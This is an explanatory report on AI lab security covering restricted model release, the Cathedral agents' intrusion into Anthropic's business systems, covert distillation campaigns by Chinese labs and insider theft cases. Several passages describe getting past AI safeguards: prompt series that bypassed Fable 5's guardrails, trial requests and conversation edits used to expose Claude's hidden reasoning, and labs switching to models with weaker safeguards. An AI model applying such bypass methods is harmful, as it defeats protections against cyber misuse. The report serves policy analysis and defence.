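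Labs may not be able to reach the top two security levels alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some of the measures would need government help, for instance with clearances and secure buildings. In an essay for IFP, an American policy institute, the RAND team from the 2024 report has proposed a national sprint to level 5, but the proposal does not commit the government to anything.

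These long preparations give rivals time to adapt, much as Soviet designers would have had years to watch an American shield being built. This comparison is an inference and does not appear in the standard.

### Restricting who may use a model

A lab can also harden itself by releasing a model to very few customers. Unlike guarding the weights, this protects the model's outputs, because people without access have no answers to copy or misuse.

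Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws before attackers did. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* (2026) reports that a user with the right prompt could get the model to uncover weaknesses in all the main operating systems and browsers, and to exploit them. One of the bugs was 27 years old. Researchers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, spoke of "vertigo" after trying it on their own code, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). OpenAI has a similar invite-only programme for vetted security researchers, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

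Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that they belonged to a private online community that looks for unreleased models, and that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. A specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said it had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The Next Web attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a supplier. The group could use the model without stealing its weights.

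On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a much stricter limit, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was the public version, with guardrails around the same underlying model. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get past those guardrails and make the model look for vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly met White House officials soon afterwards. The officials decided to cut off companies and individuals, and President Trump approved.

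The Next Web (2026) reported on 24 June that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was still allowed to use Mythos on classified networks despite the cut-off. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and both models returned on 1 July.

The Amazon episode points to a weakness in restricted release. If a lab keeps its strongest model for a few partners but sells the public a guarded version of it, the restriction is only as good as the guardrails. Anthropic's September misuse report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and in that case someone was using the model's outputs to train another model. Anthropic can only report what it detected, so this is weak evidence that misuse of these models is rare.

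### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems without touching its model weights. Four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the startup's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in. They were working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test its systems, and they exploited flaws in other companies' ordinary business software. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic named the products.

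Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, lists meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which contained some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code, or any weights.

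The two companies disagree about how much this matters. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story. Cathedral called the results a wake-up call and argued that weaknesses in everyday software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers to avoid accessing data at all, so Cathedral could have kept its access to a minimum and still broken the rules.

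They also describe the timing differently. Anthropic said that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. The 12 hours may therefore cover only the route that worked. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

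Cathedral sells security tools, so it had a commercial reason to make the intrusion sound serious. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies employ it. Anthropic had an equally obvious reason to play the intrusion down. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who read the draft at the Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said every company struggles with the risks of outside software, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

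Anthropic's statement offers more reassurance about weights than about methods. Research ideas can leak through messages and transcripts as well as code, and Cathedral reached messages about advanced models. It is unclear from the published accounts whether these messages contained anything technical. If they did, an intruder could have learned something valuable without obtaining the weights.

An unnamed US official told the Post that if such a young company could do this, China might not be far behind. That is plausible for the business systems. The test is weaker evidence that China could reach the weights, because Cathedral never reached them, and Anthropic says Cathedral failed to break into Anthropic's own software.

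### Why outputs stay exposed

A lab can lock up its weights because customers never need a copy, but it has to give customers the outputs they pay for. Securing the weights does not stop someone from buying answers through an ordinary account and using them to train a rival model.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't help much either, because text is so compact. If an answer takes up 4 kilobytes, a million answers take up 4 gigabytes, which is 1/250 of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. A lab with a large business has to send out far more than that.

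Selling access can also reveal some of a lab's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's design from its answers and how long it takes to produce them. They add that other methods are obvious as soon as the product is on sale. For example, other companies could easily notice and imitate reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

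A lab can reduce this exposure by checking customers more strictly or selling to fewer of them, but it loses business and makes life harder for honest users. Uren thinks the June export controls probably would have stopped Chinese companies from copying Anthropic's models, but only because the controls stopped practically everyone from using the models.

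## Can rivals copy a model through its outputs?

A rival can't reproduce a model exactly from its answers, but it can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing this covertly and on a huge scale. The evidence that these companies distilled Anthropic's Claude models is fairly strong, but it is much less clear how much they gained.

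### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough of these probabilities for rivals to do this. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data", meaning training material written by a model, is a better name for what developers do today.

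A developer collects prompts for the skill it wants, such as fixing software. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning the model wrote before answering. It then removes mistakes and duplicates.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to imitate the saved answers. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

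*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, but if training raises that probability to 0.9, the token adds 0.11. Training over billions of tokens makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The student tries to solve problems, a program or another model marks its attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The teacher's answers are of little direct use because the student has to learn from its own attempts, but the teacher can still write the problems or mark the attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of translating a large program into another programming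 language without breaking any features. Only a very capable model could judge whether the translation had worked.

The student ends up with some of the teacher's skills but has its own weights and design. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, made this point in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She said that distillation can help a developer speed up or skip parts of training but cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

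### When distillation breaks the rules

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone runs a large, covert campaign to reproduce a model's abilities without permission. The training method is the same in both cases, but they differ in how the developer got the original model's answers and what it was allowed to do with them.

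Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and American labs' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but whether it is also theft is disputed. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several experts who object to the word "theft", partly because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

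*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a paper from China's Fudan University, accuses Washington of a double standard. It notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The Cursor example is weak because Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to build on. The university models are a better comparison, although Toner says AI companies generally accept such research if it does not lead to a commercial competitor.

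### Transfer stations

Chinese labs mostly reach Claude through transfer stations, which are proxy services that resell access and hide who is using it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that AI labs are a minority of the customers. The others include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model than they can legally buy.

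Customers of these services pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Operators can charge so little partly because they share flat-rate subscriptions among many users, collect free credits, or in some cases pay with stolen cards. Some also cheat their customers by sending requests to a cheaper model and relabelling the answers. German researchers tested 17 of these services and found that one version of "Gemini 2.5" scored 37 per cent on a medical test, while the real model scored almost 84 per cent.

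Operators can also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from these sales, but Qian could not verify who was selling conversations to whom. Anthropic later described two cases in its September misuse report. The Chinese company SenseTime had trained on conversations bought from data vendors. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had set up its own transfer station through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on it, not its own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training, which seems the most likely explanation.

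These services have so many ordinary customers that a lab's requests are hard to pick out. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks.

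The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. According to the security association ASIS, he promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed because Kratsios had promised only to explore ways to hold those actors accountable, not to act on them.

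The campaigns continued after the memorandum. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate banking committee about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's letter attributed to Alibaba about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through roughly 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic called it the largest such attack it knew of, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) also reports. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July.

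| Anthropic's disclosure | Lab | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
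| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba went from about 640,000 exchanges a day before 5 June to at least 2.2 million a day afterwards. That would fit the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports, and would mean Alibaba sped up after Anthropic complained to the Senate. The later figure may also include earlier traffic that Anthropic missed the first time.

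Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on selling chips to China, so it has reasons to make the problem sound serious. But it has explained in general terms how it identified them. In February it linked some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Toner doubts some of the larger claims about distillation but says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies are doing it.

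The counts are a poor measure of how much training data the labs obtained. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, but Anthropic says only that it saved at least some of the conversations. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts also omit any campaigns Anthropic didn't detect, and other American labs were targets too.

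Relaying customers' requests also exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of someone in Chengdu, apparently believing that only Kimi would see them. DeepSeek passed on working login details for a Russian government database.

### The September advisory and China's reply

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the accusations on 8 September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies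 did not claim that Beijing ordered the campaigns.

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry replied the next day, calling the accusations unfounded and crediting China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). A commerce ministry spokesperson instead defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This defense does not address the fake accounts. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Anthropic's letter became public in June (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

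The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used "to train their R1 and V3 models", but at least eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after both R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after even the period the agencies give for this activity, "late 2024 to mid-2025".

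The agencies may have meant later versions of the same models. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for updates such as V3.2, which it could have improved using newer American models. The agencies may also have combined everything DeepSeek did over a longer period into one list. Either way, most of the list cannot explain the original R1, which surprised American companies because it seemed to have caught up so cheaply.

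The same problem weakens the agencies' claim about cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, so only older models such as GPT-4o could have supplied that data. DeepSeek may well have used them. When R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning from its models, but a list of mostly later models adds little evidence for that.

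The list for Moonshot is also odd. It includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on.

### What the answers cost

A rough calculation shows why distillation is attractive. Assume that each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, counting both the prompt and the answer:

151,000,000 × 5,000 = 755 billion tokens

Suppose also that the list price is $25 per million tokens, though in practice companies charge less for reading a prompt than for writing an answer. The tokens would then cost about $19 million, or between $1.9 million and $5.7 million with the grey market's discount of 70 to 90 per cent.

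Lambert assumed that exchanges were longer when he analysed Anthropic's February figures, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. The cost rises in proportion:

| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | List price | 70 per cent discount | 90 per cent discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 755 billion | $18.9 million | $5.7 million | $1.9 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $37.8 million | $11.3 million | $3.8 million |
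| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | $94.4 million | $28.3 million | $9.4 million |

Nobody outside Alibaba knows what it paid. Some accounts may have cost almost nothing because they were bought with stolen cards. The US agencies say that companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. But a transfer station selling cheap access may secretly swap in a weaker model and fill the buyer's training data with that model's answers.

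The calculation leaves out much larger expenses. The developer has to write good prompts, filter the answers, and pay engineers to work out how to use them. It also has to train the base model before distillation and run reinforcement learning afterwards. CNAS puts the cost of frontier training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run cost $300 million, grey-market answers at 5,000 tokens per exchange would add at most 2 per cent.

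Distillation also saves the developer scarce computing power, because the teacher model runs on American hardware. Lambert thinks this helps explain its appeal to Chinese labs, which have money to spend but cannot buy enough advanced chips. Getting access to a banned service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

Chinese labs can use a grey market that thousands of other customers already pay for. This somewhat resembles the Soviet countermeasures of 1987, which were cheap partly because they used existing missiles and technology. The comparison is an inference, and it is limited because a Soviet decoy had done its job once it got a warhead past the shield, while a lab that has collected a teacher model's answers still has most of the work of building its own model ahead of it.

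### How much does it help?

The US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' AI strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they put so much effort into something that did not work.

These arguments show that the companies expect to gain something, but not that distillation is the main source of their progress. If the answers cost only a few million dollars, buying them would make sense even for a modest improvement.

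Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens for all of R1's supervised fine-tuning. Lambert agrees that as much data as the exchanges contained could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the same stage, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable.

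But he does not think distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs. Researchers have often found that training a student model on a particular teacher's answers makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. He also considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure too few to matter. The 12.1 million that Anthropic later counted in two weeks of July are harder to dismiss, although they include requests that DeepSeek relayed for its customers.

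Lambert returned to the subject in August in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, on his natolambert newsletter. He thinks a teacher's answers are most useful when a lab enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, and its model needs examples of good reasoning. The lab still has much to do after that, including extensive reinforcement learning. Distillation contributes less to a model's final ability as reinforcement learning contributes more. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and in open research projects a smaller, less obvious one has often worked better.

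A researcher at the AI company Zyphra, who blogs as beren, goes further and argues that cutting Chinese labs off from American models would not slow them down much. A student model needs some early success before reinforcement learning can improve it, because a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. Distilled answers are a cheap way to provide this, but a lab can also let the model try many times and train it on the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model with no starting examples of reasoning, which worked but was less efficient and produced a somewhat awkward model. Chinese labs could also pay human experts to write examples, as American labs do. Beren says that Zyphra itself distils from other models, so the researcher has practical experience with distillation but also a stake in the debate.

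This argument is strong for answers and reasoning but weaker for other uses of a teacher model. Anthropic found that Zhipu used Claude to grade its models' outputs and that Alibaba used it to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Both uses could become more valuable as reinforcement learning grows. Lambert replies that the samples he knew of were very small, that models are unreliable graders, and that a model as expensive as Fable 5 would cost too much to use this way. His case is stronger for Fable than for the older Claude models that the labs mostly used.

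Anthropic says its own experiments showed large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that distilling general reasoning could help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills, even if the answers contained little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student model. It has not given figures for any of this, so its findings are hard to compare with Lambert's view. The two may not disagree, since distillation could greatly improve a weak model but add little to one that already has good data and extensive reinforcement learning.

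A proper test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that training at this scale would be enormously expensive. It also concedes that the pattern of Chinese models' strengths is inconclusive. These models are closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles, which might be because Chinese companies distilled the coding skills or because they put more work into skills they could sell.

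Some analysts look at how quickly Chinese models have caught up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives approximate gaps between the best American and Chinese models, read off Epoch's chart:

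| Date | US lead on the index |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 points |
| January 2025 | about 3 points |
| November 2025 | about 9 points |

In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation, since the index cannot separate distillation from Chinese labs' own engineering. The timing is another reason for caution. Most of the narrowing happened before January 2025, whereas the US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap then widened in 2025, when, according to the agencies, several companies were distilling heavily. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened even more without distillation. Still, the index gives little support to the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese progress.

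The evidence better fits Toner's view that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely behind American ones.

### Did Fable 5 train Kimi K3?

The case of Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to trace one model's influence on another. On 22 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory repeats the charge and says Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

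A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the idea. He pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, given the timing.

Xian's dates omit the period when Fable 5 was available before the US government forced its withdrawal on 12 June. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have collected Fable 5's answers more than a month before it launched K3. Developers use such data in the later stages of training, so Moonshot would not have needed to train the whole model on it. Even so, it would have had little time to collect and clean the data, retrain the model and test it.

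Anthropic's September report does not support the government's case. The campaigns it describes mainly targeted Opus, an older and less powerful line of Claude models. The only attempt on Fable that it describes in any detail, by Zhipu, failed. The agencies may have had other information, but they did not publish it or say how much data they considered significant. Moonshot probably learned something from Claude, but the public evidence does not show that Fable 5 contributed much to K3.

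### Moves and countermoves

Labs on both sides have adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned almost 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba soon moved to another group of accounts.

Anthropic tries to spot campaigns by their pattern, because a single request for help with data analysis looks innocent even when it is one of tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise such patterns, and tries to link accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together. It can also ask customers it suspects to prove their identity.

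A rival lab may spread its requests over several models and cloud services, so no single American company sees all of them. Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it will not show their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which protects honest businesses but may also hide a copying campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

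Defenders can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Several Chinese labs looked for ways to recover the full reasoning. One sent over 12,000 trial requests, most of which failed, and then ran a larger campaign using the approaches that had worked. Anthropic has since made it harder for new accounts to change earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to expose the reasoning.

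The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could work if the distiller did not notice, because it would pay for flawed data and train its model on it. But the agencies also say that Chinese companies have sophisticated tests to detect such changes. Larger changes would be easier to detect, and any honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without knowing why. Toner warns more generally that tighter controls on misuse are likely to catch legitimate customers too.

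One defence clearly changed a lab's plans. Zhipu tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve its own models' cyber skills, but Fable's safeguards made the attempts much less productive. Zhipu gave up and switched to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

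Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it released to the general public. This is some evidence that restricting release helps prevent distillation, although Anthropic might not have detected a small or careful attempt, and outsiders did gain access to Mythos Preview for other purposes. It is also unclear how much the restriction slowed the labs down, since they could still collect millions of answers from Opus.

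CNAS presents distillation as one of several ways round American limits on chips. The practice also appears not to have started as a response to better protection of model weights, because the US agencies trace it back to at least late 2024, months before Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections. To cut off rivals' supply of outputs, a lab would have to stop selling outside developers access to its best models, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will do that soon.

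## Would rivals recruit insiders?

A rival can buy a model's answers, but those answers reveal only part of how the lab trained it. An insider, meaning someone with authorised access who passes secrets to an outsider, could supply code, chip designs or training methods that customers never see. Hardening a lab's computers could push rivals towards recruiting insiders, but it could also make each insider less useful.

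### How hardening changes an insider's value

Suppose a rival has a 30 per cent chance of getting a lab's training methods by breaking into its network, and a 20 per cent chance by recruiting an employee at the same cost. The rival would choose the break-in. If better security cuts the break-in's chance of success to 2 per cent, recruiting an employee becomes ten times as likely to work as breaking in, even though employees are no easier to recruit than before.

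The lab can lower the insider's value again by dividing its secrets into compartments. A rival that needs material from five compartments may then have to recruit five people. If each approach has an 80 per cent chance of going unreported, the chance that all five go unreported is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and a single report could lead the lab to the other approaches.

These numbers are invented, and compartments work less well in practice than in the example. Some senior staff have to see several areas to do their jobs, and a rival that wants a single idea needs to recruit only one person. Still, if a lab secures its network long before it limits what employees can access, its staff will be the easiest way in until it sets those limits.

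### Espionage, theft and hiring

People often use "espionage" for three different things. In the strict sense, a government directs or pays someone to collect secrets. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes two Twitter employees who gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, but the other employee had already left for Saudi Arabia.

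Other employees steal for their own benefit. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, took confidential files as he left for the American company Uber, with no foreign government involved. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and, according to the Justice Department, called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump later pardoned him.

A private theft may still help a state. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight software exploits from his employer, a US defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025. The exploits went to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

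Finally, a company can hire people for what they know, which is usually legal. Employees may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but they can use their general skill and experience in a new job. California, where several frontier labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Wu Yonghui, for example, worked at Google for about 17 years before joining the Chinese company ByteDance in 2025 to lead AI research.

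Researchers who leave a lab still remember which experiments failed, even after they return their laptops. A new employer could save months by not repeating those experiments, and lawyers disagree about when such knowledge counts as a trade secret. A rival with enough money may therefore get much of what it wants through ordinary job offers.

### Three cases at AI companies

| Person and company | Alleged conduct | Legal position | Role of a foreign state |
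|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Took files on AI chips and supercomputers | Guilty of theft, acquitted of economic espionage, appealing | Prosecutors alleged an intent to benefit China but did not prove it |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Took files on the Grok models | xAI sued him in 2025 | None alleged |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Hid a recording device in a conference room | Pleaded not guilty, out on bond | Prosecutors raised it as a possibility but did not charge it |

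Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied files on Google's AI chips and on the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he was secretly involved with two Chinese companies at the time, including one he founded. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

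Reports of the theft's size vary because they count different things. The Justice Department refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the government's total for everything he transferred, which is 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

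In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors did not have to show that China had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reports that Judge Vince Chhabria read the law as requiring only that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit.

Chhabria decided in August that prosecutors had not shown even that. Their evidence that Ding planned to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, months after he had finished copying the files. By then, the judge wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026),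 by the lawyers Adams and Brown, points out that a defendant's ineptitude can also undermine proof of intent.

The theft convictions stood. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

The xAI case involves only American companies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in California. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

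xAI then sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint, finding that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI, and allowed xAI to try again. Even when an employee has taken files, it can be hard to show that the new employer wanted them.

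In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, and on 9 October the FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). He is charged only with intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

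Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In a court filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they wrote that Alfozan may have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

They also said that the Saudi government had paid for his wife and son's one-way tickets home, and that a Saudi military official rebooked them after the flight was cancelled. His lawyer replied that the official was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

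A judge agreed on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, while prosecutors said they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The job offer does not settle whether he was doing either, since governments and companies openly compete for AI engineers, who can accept such offers without spying.

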